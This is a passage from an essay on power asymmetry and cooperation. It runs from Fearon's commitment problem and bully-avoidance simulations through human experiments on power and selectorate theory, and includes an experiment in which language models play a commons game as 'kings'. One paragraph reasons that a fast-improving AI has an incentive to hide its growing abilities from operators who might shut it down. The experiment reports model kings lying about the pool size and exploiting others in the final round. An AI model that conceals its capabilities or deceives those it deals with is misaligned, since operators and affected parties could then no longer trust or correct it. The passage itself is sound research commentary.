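- If it waits, it can receive at most the whole prize this round. From then on, the rising power can demand 0.7 and leave it 0.3. That is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.3/0.1 = 3.7.

The declining side attacks, which leaves the rising power with an expected value of only 0.3/0.1 − 2 = 1. If the rising power could bind itself to take 0.4 of the prize in every round, it would get 4 and the declining side 6, and both would be better off than in a war. But both sides know that once the rising power is stronger, it could demand 0.7.

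The general condition for an attack, where p₁ and p₂ are the rising power's chances of winning before and after it grows, is:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

With these numbers the right-hand side is only 0.02, so a rise from 0.30 to 0.36 would be enough to cause a war. The declining side can have reason to fight even if it expects no attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. For example, Fearon argues that the United States fought Iraq over Kuwait in 1991 to prevent one country from gaining so much control over oil that it could dictate terms, rather than because it expected an invasion of its own territory.

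The historian A.J.P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, argued that every war between Europe's great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Powell (2006) showed that the same mechanism lies behind two other causes of war that Fearon had treated separately: the advantage of striking first, and disputes over things that affect future bargaining, such as strategic territory. In each case, power may shift so far and so fast that no deal made now can make up for what one side stands to lose later.

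An advantage to striking first can prevent cooperation even between very patient agents. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Tit for tat doesn't help a player who is killed by the first defection, because that player can't retaliate. In the prize example, suppose two rivals are equally strong but whoever attacks first wins 75% of the time. Each then needs more than half of the prize to refrain from attacking, so no division satisfies both. If the attacker's chance is 65%, divisions between 45% and 55% still work. Fearon doubts that such an advantage often rules out peace completely. Even in July 1914, when European leaders overestimated the benefits of attacking, it mostly made other disputes harder to settle.

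*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the commitment problem to countries racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and concludes that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before any country succeeds. The problem could also arise between people and an AI system. If the system's abilities are growing quickly, its operators may want to shut it down while they still can, even if it behaves cooperatively. The system then has a reason to hide how fast its abilities are growing.

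In the declining side's calculation, the rising power later demands everything it can get. If both sides instead expect it to settle for half, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.5/0.1 = 5.5 to the declining side, more than the 5 it would get from attacking. A rising agent therefore gains a great deal if its rivals know that it will stay restrained once it is strong. As with a refusal to cheat, competition can reward the disposition itself here only if others can verify it, because otherwise they will attack a restrained agent just as they would a greedy one.

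Another solution that doesn't depend on trust is for a rising power to give away or limit some of the sources of its new strength, as European states did when they compensated their neighbours for territory they had gained. An AI developer might share computing power with its rivals, or let them control part of its electricity supply. This reassures others only if the developer can't easily take back what it gave.

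Peaceful behaviour during the rise is much weaker evidence of a cooperative disposition. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that Fearon's and Powell's models predict that a rising state won't start a war, because it gains by waiting until it is stronger. A selfish agent would therefore keep the peace while it grows, just like a cooperative one. The prediction doesn't always hold, though. Monteiro and Debs note that Germany and Japan went to war in the Second World War even though they were weak and rising.

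### Avoiding the strong

Weaker agents don't always need an army or a coalition. Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding the bullies*, tested whether they can restrain a bully simply by dealing with someone else. In most of their simulations, 20 agents repeatedly visited one another and met over a contested resource. In each meeting, the visitor and the host chose separately whether to be aggressive or to yield:

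- If one was aggressive and the other yielded, they earned 1 and 0.4.
- If both yielded, they earned 0.6 each.
- If both were aggressive, the higher-ranked agent earned f and the other earned nothing.

The agents started without a plan and learned from their earnings over a million rounds. When rank made little difference, they settled on a rule that avoided fights. Under one such rule, visitors took the resource and hosts yielded. An agent that visited and hosted equally often averaged 0.7, more than it would have earned if everyone always yielded.

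The first bully appeared when f, the payoff for winning a fight, reached 0.4. Below that, even the top-ranked agent did better by yielding to an aggressive opponent, which gave it 0.4, than by fighting. Once f was at least 0.4, it had no reason to yield. Neither what weaker agents could do to each other nor the size of the population affected this.

What happened next depended on whether the agents could choose whom to visit.

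With random partners, more agents became bullies as f rose. At about f = 0.7 the rule collapsed, and the upper half of the ranking was always aggressive while the lower half always yielded.

When agents could choose their partners and ranks were fixed, they learned to avoid hosts who fought back and outranked them. Bullies received few visitors or none, and the rule survived among most of the other agents at every value of f. Always-aggressive agents never made up more than about 20% of the population. Low-ranked agents earned more than high-ranked ones because they attracted more visitors.

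When agents chose their partners and an agent's rank depended on its accumulated earnings, bullies lost visitors, then income and finally rank. They then learned to yield to visitors again, which made them popular and moved them back up the ranking, and they became bullies again. Every agent went through this cycle, and in the long run they all earned the same.

In that last version, agents rose by treating visitors well and became aggressive when they reached the top, although their learning rule stayed the same. Cooperative behaviour helped them rise but stopped helping once they were at the top, which makes a record of good conduct hard to interpret. The population still did well, because an agent at the top depended on visitors and soon lost its position without them.

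Foley and colleagues found that 31% of encounters turned into fights when partners were random, compared with about 11% when agents could choose partners and ranks could change. Avoidance worked even when agents changed their visiting habits very slowly, but the cycles became so long that a bully could effectively stay on top. The researchers suggest this is one reason the rich often get richer, even in societies where people can choose whom they deal with.

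The protection fails if agents can't choose their partners, because they then can't isolate a bully. It also fails if ranks are fixed, because an isolated bully keeps its strength. The hospital group that let its human buyers go had both problems. Its managers had no other buyer to turn to, and the AI agent's position no longer depended on their goodwill. An AI system that ran its own power plants and chip factories would be in a similar position relative to everyone else.

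The model also gives the bully very few ways to exert power. The bully can't buy up the alternatives, punish agents for visiting somebody else or change the payoffs. Hosts couldn't turn visitors away, however, so even a shunned bully visited others and took what it wanted. The harm was limited because a host who yielded still earned 0.4, but it would be much greater if the visitor could take everything.

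### Is conquest the exception?

An optimist might reply that these models focus too much on conflict. Very unequal species mostly coexist in one of three ways. Some relationships are mutualistic, meaning both sides benefit. Humans give gut bacteria a home and get help with digestion, and farmers look after bees because crops need pollination. Other species avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do when they can. Indifference is the most common relationship. Humans ignore nearly all the species in the ocean.

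On this view, great power makes conquest possible but gives an agent no particular reason to choose it. A more capable AI system would find it easier to destroy humans, but also easier to work with them or stay out of their way. The optimist concludes that, without further evidence, we should expect extermination to be rare, as it was in the past.

The examples show that a strong agent needs a reason to harm a weak one. Fearon's puzzle about war also implies that strength alone isn't a reason. People and AI systems can also talk to each other and negotiate, which humans and most animals can't do. People might well pay ants to inspect narrow pipes if they could explain the job.

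But greater ability can change the choice between conquest and avoidance. Suppose a resource is worth 10 to an AI system. The system can avoid a conflict by sharing the resource equally with humans, which takes 1 unit of effort and leaves it with 5 − 1 = 4. Or it can take everything, which requires 8 units of effort and leaves it with 10 − 8 = 2, so it shares. Now suppose it becomes so capable that both options require a tenth as much effort. Sharing is then worth 4.9 and taking everything is worth 9.2. The effort fell in the same proportion for both options, but conquest is now the better choice because sharing's only advantage was that it took less effort.

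Whether a strong party avoids a weaker one depends on whether it has somewhere else to go or the weaker one can hurt it. Swimmers can move to another beach, and criminal gangs often divide up a city because a war would be ruinous for all of them. If an AI system needs the same land, electricity and minerals as humans, it can't avoid them so easily. It might find new supplies, for example in space, but whether it left the old ones alone would depend on how much they were worth to it.

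Mutualism has a limit, as the database game showed. Bees are safe from farmers as long as replacing them would cost more than keeping them. A cheap pollinating robot would raise P, the farmer's payoff without the bees' help. A partner can be replaced without any hostility towards it. Horses worked alongside people for thousands of years, but their numbers in industrial countries fell steeply within a few decades of the arrival of tractors and lorries.

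Ethiopian wolves and gelada monkeys offer a more encouraging case. The monkeys let the wolves wander close to their young, which would be easy prey, and the wolves leave them alone. The two species probably tolerate each other because the wolves catch more rodents when they hunt near the monkeys, and the monkeys gain some protection from other predators. But the wolves are only moderately stronger, and they can't get the same help with hunting elsewhere. A closer comparison for humans and a vastly superior AI system would be a species that provides something its stronger partner could soon make for itself.

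Counting relationships between species is also a misleading way to judge the risk. Humans and plankton coexist peacefully mainly because people don't want to live in the middle of the ocean. The pairs that matter are those in which both sides need the same thing, and these are far fewer and have a worse record. A count of living species also leaves out those that humans have already wiped out.

Habitat loss shows why indifference is the least reassuring of the three. People who clear rainforest for farmland usually have nothing against the plants and animals that live there. They want the land, and the species that depend on it die out even though nobody set out to kill them. A commenter on Millidge's talk objected on similar grounds that competition had produced goodness among humans of roughly equal power, but that humans' treatment of other species was not encouraging.

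An indifferent AI system could do the same to people if it covered farmland with solar panels or used up the water that a city needs. That would depend on what it wanted to build and where, so we could infer little about the risk from peaceful relations with a weaker system that needed less land and power. Some forests survive on valuable land because people have generously protected them at their own expense, without any incentive, but the animals that live there cannot hold people to that choice.

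## What happens in experiments when one player gets more power?

In several experiments, researchers have given some players more power than others in games much like the shared database, first with people and more recently with language models. They assign the power to people at random, or to one of several copies of the same model, so the strong players are no different in character from the weak ones, and any difference in how they act comes from their position. But nobody in these games had to win power, so the results can't show whether competing for it favours cooperative players or ruthless ones.

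### Replacing uncooperative partners

*Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) tested whether people turn to extortion when they can drop their partners. In the experiment, 167 German students played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were the same as in the database game, with each point worth 10 cents. In every round, one member of each group, the "double player", played separately against two partners.

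In 17 groups the double player had no further power. The other 29 groups had a fourth member who sat out and earned nothing, and every ten rounds the double player could swap one partner for this person. A replaced partner then earned nothing for at least ten rounds, whereas even constant mutual defection would have paid 10 cents a round. The option to swap therefore increased what a partner lost if cooperation broke down, while the double player lost very little because a substitute was available.

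Double players mostly used replacement against uncooperative partners. They replaced a partner in 51% of cases when that partner had cooperated half the time or less, compared with 17% when the partner had cooperated more often. Cooperation increased over the game only in the groups with replacement.

A double player counted as an extortioner if they cooperated at least 10% less often than their partners did and the more cooperative partner still earned more than the less cooperative one, so that giving in was worthwhile. Only 1 of the 17 double players without the replacement option met both conditions, compared with 13 of the 29 who had it. The table gives average earnings per interaction, in cents.

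| Groups | Double player | Partners | Both sides together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement (17 groups) | 20.7 | 18.8 | 39.5 |
| Replacement, double player an extortioner (13) | 27.1 | 16.1 | 43.2 |
| Replacement, double player not an extortioner (16) | 22.1 | 22.1 | 44.2 |

Total earnings were higher when the double player could replace partners, and almost the same whether or not the double player was an extortioner. Extortion mainly moved money from the partners to the double player. The most successful extortioners answered every defection with defection but returned cooperation only 43% of the time, while their partners returned it 78% of the time. Few partners resisted, and the double players soon replaced those who did.

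Sixteen of the 29 players in the stronger position did not become extortioners. Their partners gained from this power, earning more than the partners of double players who lacked it. These 16 were more even-handed than generous, since they and their partners each cooperated in 52% of rounds.

Some of the 16 may also have tried extortion and failed. If partners defected in return when a double player defected, both sides would have had similar cooperation rates, and the player would have counted as a non-extortioner. The 5-cent advantage may therefore overstate what a player could expect to gain by trying extortion.

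### Punishing harder

Power to hurt a partner had much weaker effects. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015), 120 people played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 50 rounds. After each round, either player could pay one unit to punish the other. A weak player's punishment took one unit from the partner, and a strong player's took four. Players could also sit out a round.

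*Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2016) describes a follow-up with 120 people, in which players chose how long to cooperate, from zero to five seconds. A strong player's punishment now took six units. Everyone played one game with a partner of the same strength and one with a partner of different strength.

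| | Weak player, weak partner | Weak player, strong partner | Strong player, weak partner | Strong player, strong partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: rounds in which the player cooperated | 70% | 77% | 78% | 84% |
| Second experiment: median seconds of cooperation | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.9 |

Both weak and strong players cooperated more with strong partners than with weak ones. For strong players the difference was small, and they cooperated with weak partners about as much as those partners cooperated with them. Strong players got nothing like the one-sided cooperation that Hilbe's extortioners obtained.

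Actual punishment did not increase cooperation in either experiment, and it often provoked retaliation. In the first experiment, when two strong players met, a player who had defected against a cooperative partner switched to cooperating 71% of the time if the partner did not punish them, and 22% of the time if the partner did. Bone and colleagues suggest that the threat of heavy punishment may deter people from defecting, even though punishing them doesn't make them more cooperative.

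The two kinds of power probably had different effects because the strong players in these games still needed their partners. In the first experiment, mutual defection earned both sides nothing, and no substitute partner was available. The punishments were also mild. The heaviest cost its target 24 pence in the first experiment and 12 pence in the second, and a player who cheated still finished the round ahead of the partner who had paid to punish them. A punishment that ruined its target might work very differently.

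### Bosses and kings

In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) gave one player the power to take what others had left. They put 280 students into 70 groups of four, and each group played a single game once.

In the commons version, four players shared a pool of $120. A player who took $3 from it received only $1, and the players divided whatever remained equally. Taking $3 therefore cost every player 75 cents of their share, leaving the taker with a net gain of 25 cents. Ordinary players could take up to $30. In some groups, one player moved last, after seeing how much the others had taken. This player was either a "boss", who had the same $30 limit, or a "king", who could take everything that remained.

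Boss groups in the commons earned about as much as groups of equals, though with only eight and nine groups the experiment could have missed a modest effect. King groups earned much less. On average, the three "peasants" left about $70, and the king took about $48 of it. I calculate from these averages that the king ended with roughly $22 and each peasant with $11, a total of $55 out of a possible $120. The peasants had also taken more than players did in groups without a king, so the king's taking accounted for only part of the loss.

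A second version kept the same possible payoffs but changed who owned the money at the start. Each player began with $10 and could contribute to a common fund, which tripled the contributions. Kings could take from this fund, but on average they took only 63 cents, net of what some of them gave, out of the almost $48 that the peasants had contributed. In the commons, kings took an average of $18 out of $40, leaving aside the first $30 that any player was allowed to take.

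Cox and colleagues attribute the difference to how the peasants' actions looked to the king. A contribution to the fund looks like a gift, so the king feels some obligation to return the kindness. In the commons, the pool starts full and peasants can only take from it, so the same final amount looks like the result of greed. The kings had the same power in both versions, but their use of it depended heavily on how they saw the peasants.

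### Language models in the same game

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) turns the commons version into SovSim, a repeated game for language models. Four copies of a model share a pool worth $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, each copy earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what all four leave. The remainder then doubles, up to $120, so the pool stays full as long as the copies take no more than $60 in total per round. If less than $12 remains, the pool disappears for good.

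Borah compared four games. In the first, four equal agents choose at the same time. In the second, a boss moves last, and in the third, a king does, with the same limits as in the human experiment. In the fourth, the king also tells the peasants how large the pool is before they choose, and may lie. Each model played each game five times. The table shows how many of the five runs lasted all 12 rounds, and the average share of the remaining pool that the king took in the third game.

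| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can misreport | King's average take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 38% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 26% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
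| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 15% |
| All models, out of 55 | 52 | 36 | 15 | 7 | |

For the first six models, which Borah studied in most detail, average survival was 53% lower with a boss than with equal agents, 77% lower with a king, and 87% lower with a king who could misreport. For the other five models, it was 12%, 68% and 88% lower. A boss therefore reduced survival sharply with some models and not at all with others, while a king reduced it with most.

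GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash kept the pool from collapsing in every run when they played the king, while seven other models never did. Greater ability doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4o.

The rise from 77% to 87% is small enough to be chance. Being able to misreport mainly helped kings take a larger share. Kings played by the first six models gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, usually one that was too low, so that peasants would take less. But the kings were told that the figure need not be true and were asked to explain their strategy, which is close to inviting them to lie. They also didn't always take a lot after lying. In one run, o3's king announced $80 when the pool held $120, then took nothing so that the pool would refill.

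### Greed, short-sightedness and fear

Across all eleven models, the pool tended to last fewer rounds when the king took a larger share, with a correlation of −0.86 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Some of this is arithmetic, because a king who takes everything ends the game at once. If the peasants leave $84, a king can take up to $24, or 29%, and the pool will still refill completely. If the king takes more than that, the pool starts to shrink.

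Even a completely selfish king can earn more by preserving the pool, so a king who ruins it isn't necessarily more selfish than one who doesn't. In one run with GPT-4o mini, the peasants left $78 and the king took $72. It earned $25.50 and the game ended. Taking $18 would have earned it $21 and left $60, enough to refill the pool. If the peasants had kept behaving the same way, the king could have done this for 11 rounds, taken everything in the last round, and earned about $257.

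In a separate test, Borah asked GPT-4o mini and five other models to choose between taking as much as possible and taking a sustainable amount over several rounds, and each model chose correctly at least 92% of the time. As king, however, GPT-4o mini calculated its payoff for the current round only. It may also have misunderstood the danger, since it expected the last $6 to grow back. The printed instructions explain that the remaining pool doubles but don't mention the $12 minimum.

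Peasants also emptied the pool out of fear of the king. In one run, all three peasants, played by o3, reasoned that the king would probably take anything they left, so each should take as much as it could. Peasants played by o4-mini and GPT-5 often reasoned the same way. A king that intends to hold back gains little from its restraint if its subjects already expect it to take whatever they leave. The rising power in the previous section had the same problem when its rivals couldn't verify its restraint.

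The survival figures therefore depend not only on how selfish the king is but also on how far ahead it plans and how much the peasants trust it. They show that unequal power made these groups much more fragile, but the 77% fall doesn't measure how much more selfish power made the models.

Two people labelled samples of GPT-5's written reasoning. They classed 80% of it as concerned with the group when the model played the boss, 25% when it played the king, and none when it played a king who could misreport. The samples were small, and a model's written reasoning may not be what drives its choices.

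### Kings who waited for the last round

GPT-4o's king seemed the most restrained in the experiment until round 12, when it took about $75. In earlier rounds it typically took about $15, and the pool stayed close to full.

The king's reasoning changed at the same point. In round 11 it wrote about keeping the pool healthy for the final month. In round 12 it wrote that the pool would not regenerate again, so it no longer needed to think about sustainability and would maximise its own payoff. In the runs where o3's king kept the pool alive to the end, it also took small amounts in the early rounds and a large share in the last.

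Taking $75 in the last round gains the king only $6.25, because it receives $25 directly but loses $18.75 from its share of the remainder. The three peasants lose $56.25 between them. A king with even modest concern for the peasants would have left the money in the pool.

These kings fit the first of the three claims well, since cooperating was profitable and they cooperated for eleven rounds. They don't fit the third, because their restraint lasted only as long as it was profitable. An observer who watched only the first eleven rounds would have seen nothing wrong.

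This evidence has limits too. GPT-4o's peasants also switched to maximising their own payoffs in the last round, so the change wasn't unique to the king. People often behave differently when they know a round is the last, which is why Bone and colleagues told their players only that a game would last between 20 and 100 rounds. No real person lost anything in SovSim, and a model given a payoff formula and imaginary dollars may treat the last round as an arithmetic problem. It might act differently if it believed someone would go hungry.

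### How far the results depend on the set-up

The word "king" might have led the models to act out a familiar character from fiction. To check, Borah reran the king game with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, calling the king "Agent D" and the peasants "Agent A". The results barely changed. GPT-4o's pool survived all five runs, while GPT-4o mini's king took 98% of what remained and the pool collapsed every time.

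Making the models' answers more random didn't remove the difference between equal and unequal games either. GPT-4o's pool with a king survived in four of five runs at the two most random settings, and GPT-4o mini's never survived. Borah told the king outright in the instructions that it could take everything, and didn't test other wordings.

Five runs per game is a small sample, and the main experiment used the least random setting, so some models did almost exactly the same thing each time. Gemini's king, for example, took an average of 15.2% in each of its five runs, so we learn little more from them than we would from one. The models date from 2024 to early 2026, and developers have since released more capable ones. These might plan further ahead and so preserve the pool for longer, but better planning alone wouldn't stop a king from emptying it in the last round.

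### Limiting what the leader can take

Comparing bosses with kings also tests the only remedy Borah tried, a limit on how much the powerful player can take. Both move last and see everything, but a boss can't take more than $30 a round. Across the first six models, the pool lasted 8.2 rounds on average with a boss and 4.5 with a king. The limit made the biggest difference for GPT-5, whose pool lasted all 12 rounds with a boss and fewer than four with a king.

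However, GPT-5's boss took about $30 in every round, the most it was allowed, while each worker took about $9. At those amounts the boss earned $25.75 a round and each worker $18.75. The pool survived because the workers took little enough to offset what the boss took. As with Hilbe's extortioners, cooperation continued, but the stronger side gained more from it.

Something also has to enforce a limit. In SovSim the software did this, and the boss couldn't change the rules. The workers and peasants could do little except take more or less from the pool. They couldn't talk to one another, punish the leader or unite to replace it, as the supporters of a human ruler sometimes can.

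## Do rulers who need many supporters treat the public better?

Selectorate theory is an attempt to predict how a ruler will treat the public based on the number of supporters the ruler needs, whether these are a dictator's generals or a prime minister's voters. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in their 2003 book *The Logic of Political Survival* and in several earlier articles.

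The theory describes every political system with two numbers. The selectorate, S, is everyone with a formal say in who rules. The winning coalition, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler must keep to stay in power. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives some examples. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate was 197 barons and the pope. Saddam Hussein's Iraq let every adult vote, so its selectorate was large, but his coalition was a small group of kinsmen and elite troops. In a democracy, both numbers are large. Even so, a prime minister who needs half the seats in parliament, and about half the votes in each, can govern with the support of a quarter of the voters.

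A ruler can spend the state's revenue on public goods, which reach everyone, or on private goods, which reach only the coalition. Courts, clean water and national defence are mostly public goods, while monopolies, bribes and protection from prosecution are private ones. The ruler keeps whatever revenue is left. A challenger then makes a rival offer and takes over if enough of the ruler's supporters defect and the challenger can assemble a winning coalition.

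The theory assumes that rulers want to stay in power, but not that they are greedy. A ruler who wants to end poverty has to hold office to do it, so he or she must first satisfy the same supporters a greedy ruler would.

### Ten supporters or a hundred

Suppose a ruler has a budget of 1,000 units a year, and each unit spent on public goods is worth 0.05 to every resident. Spending the whole budget on public goods is then worth 50 to each resident. Dividing it as private goods among a coalition of W supporters gives each supporter 1,000/W. Ten supporters would get 100 each and prefer private goods, while a hundred would get only 10 each and prefer public goods. The two options are equal at W = 20, because one unit shared among 20 people is 0.05 each.

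In a country of a million residents, the public goods would be worth 50 million units in total, and the private goods 1,000. A ruler with ten supporters still chooses private goods, because nearly all of the public goods' value would go to people who can't affect who rules.

The switch is less abrupt in the full model, which Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) present in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*. In this model, supporters value each additional unit of a good less than the one before, so rulers provide a mixture of public and private goods, and the public share rises gradually with W. Many real policies are also mixtures. For example, several African governments bought farmers' crops below the world price, then handed out cheap loans, seed and fertiliser. A government can reserve fertiliser for its supporters, whereas a fair crop price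 would have helped every farmer.

### Why loyalty can be cheap

The ruler with ten supporters doesn't have to pay them 100 each, because a challenger could offer them that much for one year but can't guarantee them a place afterwards. Once in power, the challenger will learn which members of the selectorate are the most reliable, and may replace the people who helped. In the model, a defector's chance of a lasting place is W/S, which is 1% when W = 10 and S = 1,000.

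Let g be what each supporter gets from the ruler every year, and let the discount factor δ be 0.9. A supporter's two options are worth:

- Stay loyal: g/(1 − δ) = 10g
- Defect: 100 now, plus a 1% chance of g in every later year, or 100 + 0.01 × 9g

Staying is at least as good if g is about 10.1. The ruler therefore spends 101 units on loyalty and keeps 899. The same calculation for other systems gives:

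| Winning coalition | Selectorate | Each supporter gets | Everyone else gets | Ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 50.1 | 0 | 900 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10.1 | 0 | 899 |
| 10 | 20 | 18.2 | 0 | 818 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Supporters cost more when the selectorate is smaller, because a defector is more likely to get a place under the next ruler. With a coalition of 100, the ruler loses all of this advantage. Supporters rely on public goods, which they would still receive if a challenger left them out, so the ruler has to match the challenger's whole budget. The last row shows zero only because the example is simplified. In the full model, even rulers with large coalitions keep something, but less than those with small ones.

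Patience made cooperation easier in the database game, but here it makes supporters easier to exploit, because patient supporters care more about keeping their places than about a challenger's one-off bonus. If their patience, δ, falls from 0.9 to 0.5, each supporter needs 50 units a year instead of 10.

The table also shows who would want to change the system. Rulers do best with a tiny coalition and a huge selectorate, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compare to a dictatorship where everyone can vote but the elections are rigged. People outside the coalition want it to be large. Its members lose from growth at first, because the rewards are divided among more people, but beyond a certain size they gain, because the ruler has to spend more on everyone. In a monarchy, the king and a small court might agree to keep others out. If the court grows large enough anyway, the courtiers may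 begin to press for further growth while the king still opposes it.

A larger W stops helping the public once it passes about half the selectorate. If a challenger needs the support of 990 of the 1,000 members, 11 loyal members can block every challenger. The ruler then needs to satisfy only those 11 and can go back to rewarding them with private goods. A rule that makes leaders very hard to remove can therefore have the same effect as a small coalition.

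### The bandit who stays

The economist Mancur Olson gave a different reason why a selfish ruler might provide public goods. In a 1993 article, *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, he compared roving bandits, who take everything from a village and move on, with a stationary bandit, who robs the same people every year. The stationary bandit leaves people enough to make working worthwhile, because next year's takings depend on their work.

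Suppose a country produces 100 units with no taxes, and production falls by one unit for every percentage point of tax. A tax of 80% raises 16 units, because the country produces only 20. A tax of 50% raises 25 units, the most possible, so a selfish ruler would not set the tax any higher.

The ruler also gains from some public goods. A ruler who taxes production at 50% will build a road that costs 10 units if it raises production by 25, because the ruler collects 12.5 in extra tax. If the road raises production by only 15, the ruler won't build it, because the extra tax would be only 7.5, even though the country as a whole would gain.

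Rulers take less if they also earn income in the economy they tax. With the same numbers, a ruling group that earns a quarter of the country's income does best with a tax of 33%. One that earns half or more does best by taxing only to pay for useful public goods. Olson and Martin McGuire used this kind of reasoning to explain why a selfish majority would treat a minority better than a selfish dictator would.

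Olson's bandit needs no supporters and faces no challenger, so this restraint could survive where the selectorate theory predicts none. But it requires a ruler who expects to stay, since one who expects to fall next year may as well take everything now. It also requires subjects who produce something worth taxing. If the ruler could get the same income from an oil field, the subjects' work would no longer protect them. Hendrycks found the same weakness in reciprocity.

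### What the first cross-country tests found

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compared the 176 most democratic leaders since 1952 with 179 of the most autocratic. Income per person grew by an average of 3.04% a year under the democrats and 1.78% under the autocrats. At those rates, an income of $500 in 1950 would have reached about $2,200 by 2000 in a democracy and $1,200 in an autocracy. (The article gives $4,480 for the democracy, which is an arithmetical slip.)

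This compares averages, and democracies differ from autocracies in many other ways. A more distinctive prediction is that bad policy helps some rulers stay in power. To test it, the researchers defined good performance as avoiding military conflict and having income growth in the top quarter of countries. They defined bad performance as having one of the largest gaps between the official and black-market exchange rates, since such a gap lets a ruler enrich friends by selling them cheap foreign currency. The table shows how long leaders of each type lasted.

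| Coalition and performance | Half still in office after | A quarter after | A tenth after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, good | 4.5 years | 8 years | 12.5 years |
| Large, bad | 1.5 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| Small, good | 5 years | 8.5 years | 13.5 years |
| Small, bad | 4 years | 10 years | 19 years |

Among leaders who relied on large coalitions, good performance was linked to longer survival at every stage of their tenure. Among those who relied on small coalitions, it was linked to slightly better survival at first, but the leaders who lasted longest ruled countries with thriving black markets. This fits the theory, although the causation could partly run the other way, since a ruler who is already secure may have less reason to stop friends from profiting.

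The measure of coalition size was crude, as its inventors said. They gave each country up to four points and divided the total by four. A country got one point, for example, if its regime was not military and another if its executives were not chosen by heredity or in rigged elections. Gorbachev's Soviet Union in 1990, India and Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore all scored 0.75, as the United States generally did before the presidency of Ulysses S. Grant.

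### A statistical mistake and its repair

The 2003 book contained many more tests, with controls for democracy and income, and coalition size seemed to pass nearly all of them. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a mistake in the method. Countries with large coalitions usually have high democracy scores too, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The book controlled only for the difference between each country's democracy score and the score its coalition size would predict, so whatever the two measures had in common counted entirely as an effect of coalition size. Clarke and Stone proved that this gives the same estimate for coalition size as leaving democracy out altogether.

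They then reran the tests with the actual democracy scores. Of 70 estimated effects, 28 were no longer statistically significant and five became significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70. In the book, moving from the smallest coalition to the largest raised government spending by 2.3% of national income, but in the corrected version it lowered spending by 4.5%. The book's estimate that the largest coalitions add 13.5 years of life expectancy was more than four times the corrected one.

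There is still a case for the theory. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues believe that large coalitions produce a free press, civil liberties and independent courts. If so, comparing countries with the same democracy score hides part of the effect of coalition size. Clarke and Stone's corrected figures show how much coalition size adds once democracy is held constant, which could be very little even if large coalitions were the reason democracies perform well. But the book claimed that coalition size outperforms democracy in a direct comparison, and the corrected tests don't support that.

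Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who developed the theory, accepted the criticism of their method and published new tests in the same issue of the journal. *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008) controlled for the parts of democracy that their measure of coalition size doesn't include. Coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction for 28 of 31 public and private goods, and for 25 of them it explained more of the variation than the other parts of democracy did.

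The answer depended heavily on how the researchers measured coalition size and treatment of the public. When Clarke and Stone used a different measure of coalition size, only two results supported the theory, while ten contradicted it and 17 were statistically insignificant.

V-Dem, a project that asks thousands of experts to rate countries' political institutions, has since provided better data. In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) used these ratings to build a new measure of coalition size and compared it with eight standard measures of regime type. The new measure generally accounted better for 30 indicators of government policy, both across all countries and within democracies and non-democracies separately. This removes the worry that the theory only restates the difference between democracy and dictatorship. But a closer statistical fit doesn't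 establish that coalition size causes the policies, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith had a theory to defend when they designed the measure.

In *Behind the Throne*, Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025) tried to measure coalitions directly by asking roughly 1,000 country experts which social groups supported some 2,000 regimes between 1789 and 2020. Autocracies had smaller coalitions than democracies on average, but differed greatly from one another, and their formal institutions explained only part of the difference. Studies that infer coalition size from institutions, as the 2003 book did, therefore contain considerable error.

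### Does democracy itself make people better off?

Other researchers have compared democracies with autocracies without measuring coalitions. Their results are less direct evidence about the theory, but some of their study designs are stronger.

In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and three other economists followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democratic during an economic crisis, which can make democracy look harmful or helpful depending on when the comparison starts. So the economists compared countries that became democratic with others whose incomes had been following a similar path. Twenty-five years after the change, income per person was about 20% higher than it would otherwise have been. That is roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year, a little over half the gap between democratic and autocratic leaders in the simple comparison.

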